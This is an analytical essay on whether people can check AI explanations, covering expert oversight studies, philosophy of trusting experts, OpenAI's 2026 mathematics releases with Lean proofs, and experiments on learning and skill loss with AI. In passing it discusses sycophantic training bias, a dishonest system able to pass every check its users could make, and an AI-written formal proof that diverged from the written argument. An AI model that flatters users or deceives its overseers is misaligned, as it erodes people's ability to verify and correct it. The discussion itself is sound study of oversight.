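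Experts also check against the original material when nobody is testing them. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an AI system from Anthropic that runs scientific analyses, on their own tissue images. All ten looked at images to assess its work, and four opened the data in a separate viewer. One asked the system to check how it had drawn the boundaries between cells, got back static plots, and went elsewhere to look at "the actual cells and markers". The biologists needed to know the tissue to judge the images, but that knowledge would have been of little use without the images. The researchers planted no errors, so the study gives no detection rate.

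There is less evidence about programmers. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant. They also cite a survey of 162 people who build software with language models, in which reported checking habits varied with experience. As Hugie and colleagues describe them, neither study counted the errors that participants missed.

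### How far expertise protects

Expertise partly protects people from accepting wrong AI explanations. It seems to help most when experts can check a claim against other evidence, such as a scan or a patient's file, and least when the AI system gives an overall judgement or repeats the expert's own mistake. This interpretation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A proper test would give the same experts both checkable claims and overall judgements.

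The comparisons have another weakness as evidence about AI explanations. Even the least experienced mammogram readers were radiologists, who knew far more than a patient who asks a chatbot about her results. The gap between a specialist and a layperson could be much larger than the gap between senior and junior specialists. The groups may also differ in more than knowledge, such as in confidence or willingness to contradict a machine. None of the experiments tested the same people before and after they lost practice.

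Expertise can also lead people to reject correct AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring background made teaching decisions with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed wrong advice more often, but they were more accurate overall because they also followed the right advice, which the tutors sometimes rejected. Most groups did worse than the AI system would have done alone.

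How useful an expert's objections are depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the experts in *EduPanel* kept catching 44% of errors and rejecting 10% of correct outputs. If a quarter of the outputs were wrong, as in that experiment, they would rightly reject 11 in every 100 and wrongly reject between 7 and 8. If only one output in ten were wrong, they would rightly reject about 4 and wrongly reject 9, so most of their objections would be mistaken. That is a minor drawback if an objection only leads to a second look and a missed error could do serious harm, but a major one if the expert simply overrules the system.

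Both experts and non-experts would probably behave differently outside these experiments. In most of them, between a quarter and a half of the outputs were wrong, far more than many users of current AI systems would expect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use AI to generate diagrams and varied the error rate from 10% to 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. If errors also make people more careful, the experiments probably overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary use, where they may see a long run of good answers before a bad one.

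## Judging an explanation without knowing the subject

Most people can't check a doctor's diagnosis or an engineer's calculations, but they take the medicine and drive over the bridge, and few people would call that foolish. If it is reasonable to trust human experts this way, it might be reasonable to trust a reliable AI system too. A reader could then have good grounds for accepting an explanation without knowing enough to check it.

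### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of trust. Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence that a drug doesn't work and a patient has none. The patient may still have evidence about the researcher, such as signs that she has done the research needed to answer the question. Hardwig argued that this gives the patient a good reason to believe her, even if he could never understand her evidence. Otherwise, most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

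Hardwig also thought that people who insist on making up their own minds about everything end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Only someone with the expert's training can tell whether a patient's objection is good, and the patient may have to accept that it isn't, even if it still seems good to him. The main exception concerns honesty, since a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who stands to gain from the answer or is covering for colleagues.

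This defence does not extend easily to AI systems. In Hardwig's account, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. An AI system that has just read the relevant statute might qualify, but the same system can answer just as confidently without looking anything up, and the reader may not be able to tell whether it has. Hardwig also admitted that to confirm a suspicion that his doctor was incompetent, "I would have to know what doctors know". He could ask other doctors, but he would then be relying on them.

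People can also gain beliefs through deference without understanding them. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig can verify the physicist's credentials and perhaps even know that the claim is true without having any idea what a quark is. Someone who accepts an AI explanation purely on trust could be in the same position.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

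People can have good reasons to trust an explanation they cannot check themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. People face a similar choice when an AI system contradicts their accountant, or when two AI systems contradict each other.

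Novices usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they don't know whether the premises are true. But they can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman considers an inconclusive sign of superior knowledge. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Neither sign helps much in judging a language model. It writes fluently about subjects it gets wrong, and it can produce a rebuttal to almost any objection, whereas a human expert who is wrong may eventually run out of replies.

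Agreement between experts has a different weakness. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, even if the guru is usually right. To state the point exactly, suppose that expert X believes a claim and the novice then learns that expert Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees with X, given that the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, given that the claim is false)

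If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1 and the novice learns nothing from their agreement. This can happen even if Y doesn't always copy X.

Suppose two AI systems each get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Their agreement on an answer is stronger evidence that it is correct if they make different mistakes than if they make the same ones.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Eight mistakes in common |
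|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| They disagree | 18 | 4 |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 98.8% | 91.7% |

Agreement between systems is strong evidence if their mistakes are unrelated, but barely better than one system's answer if they have eight mistakes in common. Systems that learned from much the same text could easily share mistakes, for example if hundreds of websites repeat an outdated tax rule. How many they share in practice has to be measured, but a novice has no reason to assume the number is small. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third parties.

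In Goldman's account, credentials work because established experts have tested a newcomer's command of the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on a professional exam or a published test. But a person who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years with patients, so the exam is a reasonable guide to abilities it doesn't test. An AI system's score is a less certain guide to anything beyond the test. Someone who knows the subject also has to write the test and mark it.

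Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that comparison without knowing any pharmacology. Someone who asks an AI system about its developer's products should be similarly careful. But the developer has no stake in most of the questions people ask, such as whether a landlord must return a deposit, so knowing its interests is little help in judging those explanations. Goldman thought field-wide biases were the hardest for novices to detect, because the other experts they consult share them. If every developer trains its system to give answers that users like, people won't detect that bias by comparing several systems.

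### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work, because there are so many wrong ways to repair a car that a lucky guess is unlikely.

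By this standard, a novice who has followed an AI system's advice on 20 appliance repairs can have good grounds for trusting it about such repairs. Such grounds are much harder to get for explanations of law, history or science, because the novice may never see the outcome. Someone who already knows the right answers must then judge the explanations. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, and acknowledged that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

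A track record must also include the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems that had gone at least a decade without progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. Two months later it released far more results. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This time it also published statistics on the number of attempts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. People can learn from a success rate how often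 a model fails, but they would need the unsolved problems to see what it fails on.

### Checks that need little knowledge

All five kinds of evidence are about the source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to try to settle a question themselves when experts disagree. But some explanations come with a test that a novice can run.

The simplest way to judge an explanation without knowing the subject is to act on it and see what happens. If an AI system explains that a fridge is warm because dust has covered its coils, the owner can clean them and wait a day. If the fridge cools, that supports both the explanation and the advice, though the fridge might have recovered anyway. This is a poor way to test an explanation of chest pain, because acting on a wrong one could be dangerous.

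Code is also easy to test, because anyone can run it. Someone who can't program can ask an AI system for a script that adds up a month's invoices and compare the total with one worked out by hand. But the comparison covers only the cases in that month. If nobody received a refund, the script could be adding refunds instead of subtracting them, and the user wouldn't find out without thinking to test one. Security flaws are even harder to detect, because a program with a serious flaw can still produce the right output.

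Readers can also ask a second AI system to check the first, which takes no subject knowledge. In the example of two systems with unrelated mistakes, a reader who set aside every answer on which the systems disagreed would set aside 18 answers and avoid nine of the first system's ten mistakes. If the systems shared eight mistakes, the reader would set aside four answers and avoid only two mistakes. A disagreement is a useful warning in either case, but the reader then has to decide which system to believe, which is the problem Goldman's novice started with.

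In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes asking another of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, about OpenAI's October results. It called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Either the result is wrong or GPT-5.6 Sol is, and the model recommended "a complete expert audit".

A second system is more useful if it shows where the problem is. Three mathematicians suspected that the paper and code for an earlier OpenAI proof didn't match, and asked GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to look for a mismatch. It identified a passage in the paper and the lines of code that differed from it. Its agreement was weak evidence because they had told it what they suspected, but they could look up the lines themselves. A reader without their training could not have judged whether the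 difference mattered.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a stricter kind of checker. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. The checking program follows fixed rules and doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. If it accepts a proof with no gaps or extra assumptions, a reader can be very confident that the formal statement is true without understanding any of the argument.

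OpenAI tested the limits of this on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was providing Lean proofs for many of them, and Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had one. In August, all ten of its results had complete Lean proofs, as Quartz (2026) reported.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he is concerned about those without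 a Lean proof.

Even when a Lean proof exists, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the announced result. Suppose a company announces a proof of the old conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal statement has "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean will accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. A schoolchild could spot this mistake by reading one line. In research mathematics, that line may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong, and checking them takes a specialist. Such mistakes are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of problems written in Lean, invites users to report and fix them.

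A reader who wants to understand the result has a further problem, because the formal proof and the written explanation can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the expression equals 1, but the faulty version gives −1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, but the written explanation was still wrong.

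Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers say that the Lean proof can't confirm the paper's argument, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. *Unit* (2026) presents a new proof checker that makes it easier to compare a formal proof with a written one, but people still have to make the comparison.

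Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. They rank the task as harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in general. That limit doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with one Lean proof, and a system that translated most texts faithfully would still be useful.

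Machine-checked proof is therefore the best case for judging without subject knowledge, but it verifies conclusions much better than explanations. Most of the fields where people ask AI systems for help also have nothing like it. Nobody can write out a medical diagnosis or a reading of a tenancy law in a form that a computer can check this way.

### When the system is better than the person checking it

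An AI system may be more accurate than the person reviewing it, and the reviewer can then do harm by rejecting right answers. Suppose a system gets 1 answer in 100 wrong. There are 99 right answers for each wrong one, so overruling the system reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 99 times as likely to reject a given wrong answer as a given right one, even if the reviewer always replaces a wrong answer with the right one.

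Few reviewers are likely to be that discriminating. The experts who reviewed *EduPanel*'s output were only 4.4 times as likely to reject an error as a correct item, so overruling the system would help only if more than about 19% of its output were wrong. As systems improve, a reviewer with the same skill who overrules them goes from helping to doing harm. The reviewer should then follow Hardwig's advice to the patient, which is to raise the objection but not act on it alone.

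This weakens the argument about lost knowledge, since losing the ability to check a system matters less if using that ability makes results worse. But a system that is better on average may still be worse on some kinds of question, and somebody has to find out which. People would also still have to make several kinds of judgement.

Some questions are about aims. A tenant might rather stay on good terms with her landlord than claim a penalty, and an accurate account of the law can't settle that for her. She needs to know her choices, but she doesn't need to be able to check the law.

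Others concern facts that the system never received, such as that the tenant's room is in her landlord's own home. Such omissions should become rarer if systems get better at asking for missing information. Unusual cases are harder to deal with, because a track record consists mostly of ordinary cases and recognizing an unusual one takes some knowledge of what is ordinary.

Honesty is the hardest quality to judge without knowing the subject. Hardwig observed that experts' dishonesty matters less to their peers, who can test one another's arguments and will detect it, than to laypeople, who can't. People who lose subject knowledge therefore depend more on the honesty of the system that explains things to them, and have fewer ways to test it. A dishonest system that knew more than its users could pass every check they were able to make.

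### Leaving it to the experts

Perhaps most people don't need to check explanations, as long as somebody can. Societies already work like this. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. He suggests that in such cases the community may know something that no single member knows. If a few thousand specialists in each field could judge AI explanations, everyone else could rely on their judgment.

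This is a good reply to the claim that everyone must stay expert. But it requires institutions to make specialists' judgement available to other people, which is already difficult in mathematics, where answers are definite and computers can check proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's October manuscripts in his own area and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae. The average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, but if a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years.

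Some of the necessary institutions are beginning to appear. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study has urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. International Business Times reports that OpenAI consulted the panel before the October release and published estimates of computing power, but did not publish the prompts or the model's name. The panel can advise companies but does not appear able to compel them. A layperson following Goldman's advice would also want to know more about the panel's independence, since Business Standard describes it as independent but reports that OpenAI formed it.

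Later that month OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Their caution is reasonable, but until they publish the proof, anyone else who believes the result is relying on the company and the committee.

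Everyday explanations are harder to oversee, because no expert sees most of them. A textbook has many readers, some of whom know enough to report its mistakes, but an AI system's answer about a deposit may only ever be read by the tenant who asked. Specialists could still sample such answers, with users' consent, and publish the error rates for each kind of question. This would give novices a track record they can't compile themselves. The sampling would have to continue, since the record for one version of a system may not hold for the next.

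The specialists would also need to be independent of the system they were judging. Goldman's formula applies to people as well as to machines. If 100 tax advisers all ask the same AI system and pass on what it tells them, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single answer from it, however qualified they are. A society could keep all its advisers and still lose its check on the system, unless enough of them kept working out some answers themselves.

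## What people learn when AI does part of the work

Specialists can act as a check on AI systems only if enough people become specialists in the first place. The argument's second premise is that they do so through unassisted practice. Most of the experiments on this involve learners, whose risk is a failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work while they were training. (Experts who stop practising risk deskilling instead.)

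Doing a task requires more of people than reading about it. To follow a worked solution to 3/4 ÷ 1/2, a student only has to recognise the rule that you divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying. A student who works out the answer has to recall the rule, and may turn over the first fraction instead of the second, getting 2/3 instead of 1½. A teacher may mark this wrong, or the student may notice that 3/4 is more than 1/2, so the answer must be more than 1. The student can use the same test on any division of this kind, including one done by an AI system. A student who sees only the correct working never makes the mistake and has less reason to look for the test.

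Bainbridge wrote that plant operators develop their knowledge of a process through use and feedback. But a good explanation could warn readers about mistakes such as turning a fraction upside down, and an AI system could answer as many questions as they had. Researchers can measure how much of the learning from use and feedback this replaces by having some people practise with AI and others without it, then testing everyone without it.

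### A chatbot in the maths classroom

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this type, conducted at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions over one semester. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised a set of problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

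The researchers varied only how students practised. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group of classes had a tutor built on the same model, which gave hints instead of answers and had access to the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table shows average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

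| | Books only | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any help allowed | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, with no help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

The chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot classes scored 17% lower than the classes that had only books, a gap of about five marks because the exam was hard for everyone. The tutor classes did about as well as the classes that had only books.

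The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but it did not raise students' exam marks, even though it more than doubled their practice marks. Marks earned with help were a poor guide to what students had learned. Students with the chatbot did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking it for solutions they should have worked out themselves. The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam marks. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had often made logical errors on the matching practice problem, and its arithmetic errors had at most a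 weak effect.

The chatbot's errors did affect practice marks. The researchers estimate that chatbot users would score about 36 marks higher than the books-only classes on a problem the chatbot always got right, and about 9 marks lower on a problem where it always made an error of logic. Many students evidently handed in wrong answers from the chatbot, although they had just heard the topic explained and had a textbook on the desk. They relied too much on the chatbot while they were still learning what they needed to know to avoid doing so.

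### Programmers learning a new library

School students might copy answers because they don't care about fractions or combinatorics. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 working adults, most of whom had been programming for at least four years. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python that lets a program work on one job while it waits for another.

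Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and code that retrieved records and handled any that were missing. All of them had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a correct solution to either task on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find faults in code that used it.

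The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 4.15 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by those averages. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly three quarters of the people who worked without AI would score higher than the average AI user.

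The AI group gained little in return. They were slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). They all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors in code. Of all the questions, these are closest to what a programmer does when checking code from an AI system. The people without AI probably did better on them because they had dealt with more errors, with a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors concerned Trio itself, such as leaving out the keyword "await", without which certain functions never run. To fix such an error, a programmer has to learn how the library handles these functions, which the quiz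 also tested. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers had not planned to break the scores down by type of question, and with 26 people in each group, a difference between types could be partly luck.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What the person did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
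|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or verify code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

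The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, about what people scored without AI. So the average harm in this experiment came entirely from half of the users.

People who repeatedly asked the AI to find their mistakes scored lowest. They sent it between 5 and 15 messages and took longer than anyone else, but they left the checking to the AI and finished the session knowing very little about how to do it themselves. People who retyped the AI's code by hand learned no more than people who pasted it.

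The groups are tiny, and the best score in the table is the average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have done just as well on the quiz if they had let the assistant do all the work. The researchers defined the six patterns after watching the recordings, and grouping people this way can make messy scores look tidier than they are. The table suggests which habits preserve learning, but only an experiment that assigned people to those habits could show it.

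The study's setup probably encouraged the worst habits. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, and none of them needed Trio for their job. These conditions differ from those of a course, but may be closer to those of an office with a deadline. Afterwards, some of the AI users said they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the details.

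### Giving up sooner

People who practise with AI might also become less willing to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports three short experiments on 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two experiments used fractions, and one used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar during practice and could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and they had three more problems to do alone. The other participants worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

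| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could solve the practice problems by copying its answers. That left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before giving anyone AI. The gap in solving shrank to six percentage points, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

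In all three experiments, the gap in skip rates is about half the gap in solve rates. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so up to half of the apparent loss of ability may have come from people giving up. The reading result also looks more like a loss of effort than a loss of learning, because five practice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading. Perhaps people who had just lost a tool that did the work for them were annoyed, or saw no point in trying. The researchers tested them immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last a day.

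A loss of effort would still matter for checking, because someone who knows how to test an AI explanation but no longer makes the effort is no better protected than someone who doesn't know how.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. Of those with access, 61% had mostly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. The people who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The people who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the people who never had access to it (77% and 7%).

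People who had AI and ignored it solved 89% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than people who never had it. Neither group used AI, so AI can't explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined than the rest, even though their scores on the three screening problems did not clearly set them apart. Hidden differences of the same size could account for the whole gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, so that gap doesn't show that only asking for answers does harm.

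### Learners who kept their gains

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI and retain what they learned after they stop using it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool, including ChatGPT, and about two thirds of those did. All the students then took a short multiple-choice test, and about a week later they took a longer one and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

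Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and those who had been allowed AI did 6.7 points better. A week later, students without AI got 49.5% right, and the others did 5.1 points better. Each advantage is about 0.27 standard deviations, which is larger than the harm Bastani and colleagues found (0.19). Students who had studied with AI also wrote second essays that were clearer and more relevant to the question.

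Some of the gain on the first test may not be real, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking explains at most about a third of the gain. Students in the bottom quarter by earlier grades improved by only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for everyone else, though the groups were small.

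The researchers had a language model read the students' chats and sort them by whether the AI had worked with the student, for example by explaining concepts, or had done the work instead. Students who let the AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group while they had it, but no better a week later. Students who worked with the AI showed the opposite pattern, although their later advantage in essays is too small to be sure of. The two groups' test results are harder to tell apart. After a week, students who worked with the AI scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group and those who let it do the work scored 0.19 above, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Like the programmers, these students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

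AI tutors have often produced gains as well. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got none, and about as much as those who got human hints. Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Students gained most where the AI acted as a coach, as in after-school English classes in Nigeria where teachers guided students' work with a chatbot. The losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner.

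Workers can learn from AI on the job too. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-service staff whose AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved by about 15%. When system outages took the assistant away, the staff kept some of their gains, which suggests they had learned better ways of handling customers from it. An outage is a more natural test than a quiz because the staff were still doing their ordinary job, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad suggestion from the assistant. The staff could also have learned from customers' replies whether an answer had worked, and someone reading an AI summary of gene editing doesn't get that feedback.

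### Effort or independence

In each experiment, people mostly learned the part of the work they did, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The Turkish students who let a chatbot solve their problems became worse at solving problems. The programmers who met fewer errors fell furthest behind at finding errors. The Middlebury students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and did better on questions about what they had read.

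The programmers and students also had different goals. The programmers had to finish quickly, while the students had to learn a topic and could win money by doing well on the tests. Both Middlebury groups studied for about the same time because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes point out that students usually choose how long to work, and that many use AI to save time. If a student learns 10% more per minute with AI but studies for half as long, she learns 55% as much as she would have without it.

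People can therefore practice with an AI's help. The programmers who asked the assistant about concepts and then wrote and repaired the code themselves did about as well as those who had no assistant. Their work still counts as unassisted practice for this argument, because the AI did not produce the answer. Two other programmers, who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, are harder to square with the premise. So are the Middlebury students, whose essays the AI partly wrote. If their results hold up, people can sometimes learn from a finished answer, provided they work on it.

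The second premise should therefore be weaker than in the original argument. People can learn a lot about a subject from AI explanations, especially facts and concepts in a field that is new to them, if they work to understand the explanations. But when AI does the work, they seem to miss practice with mistakes. This matters for checking, because a reader who has only seen correct working has little experience of how working goes wrong. The evidence for this last step is thin, and rests mainly on one unplanned breakdown of quiz scores from 52 people. A more direct test would be to show learners a faulty AI explanation afterwards and count how many caught the fault, but none of these experiments did that.

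People can learn this way, but it is hard to keep making the effort with a finished answer on the screen, and many don't. In the second fractions experiment, about 70% of the people who used the AI mostly asked it for answers when they had a free choice. About a third of the AI users at Middlebury had the AI do the work for them, even though they had an incentive to learn. Among the programmers, 21 of 25 asked the assistant to explain something at least once, but four of those 21 still ended up leaving all the coding to it, and the other four people only ever asked for code.

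### Minutes and weeks

All of these experiments were short compared with the time it takes to learn a trade. Liu and colleagues' experiment took each person about 15 minutes. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. The Turkish trial ran for a semester but covered only about 15% of the maths curriculum, and students took each exam at the end of the session it covered. The Middlebury experiment left a week between tests, which is longer than most.

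The few results from delayed tests are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments in which AI users were still ahead later, one on writing cover letters after a day and the other on modifying code after a week. But Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pools many studies of university students, found no reliable link between how long students used AI and how much it affected their learning. This gives some reason to doubt that the harm or benefit grows quickly, but a course lasting a term is short compared with the years it takes to become a doctor or an engineer.

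A 15-point gap on a quiz could close within a week if the programmer kept using the library and ran into the errors that the assistant had spared her, but it could persist if the assistant kept handling those errors. The programmers in these experiments had to question a chatbot, and some of them learned while working out what to ask. AI agents now write, run and correct code with much less involvement from the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with them.

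## What happens to skills that experts stop using

Most of the people in those experiments were learning something new. An accountant who starts using AI after 20 years in the job already knows enough to check its answers, and she may keep that knowledge. The argument applies to her only if her skills fade when she stops using them, and if working with AI means she stops using them. Psychologists have been studying skill loss since the early twentieth century, but there is much less research on how AI affects experts.

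### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 studies of how much skill people lose when they stop practising. In a typical study, researchers trained people to a set standard, tested them immediately, and tested them again after a period without using the skill. Arthur and colleagues divided the change in score by the standard deviation to get d, which is negative when people got worse. The share of the skill lost at a given d depends on the standard deviation. At a d of −1, an average score of 90 would fall to 85 if the standard deviation were 5 points, and to 70 if it were 20.

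They set aside 11 extreme results and sorted the other 178 by the length of the gap.

| Time without practice | Results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

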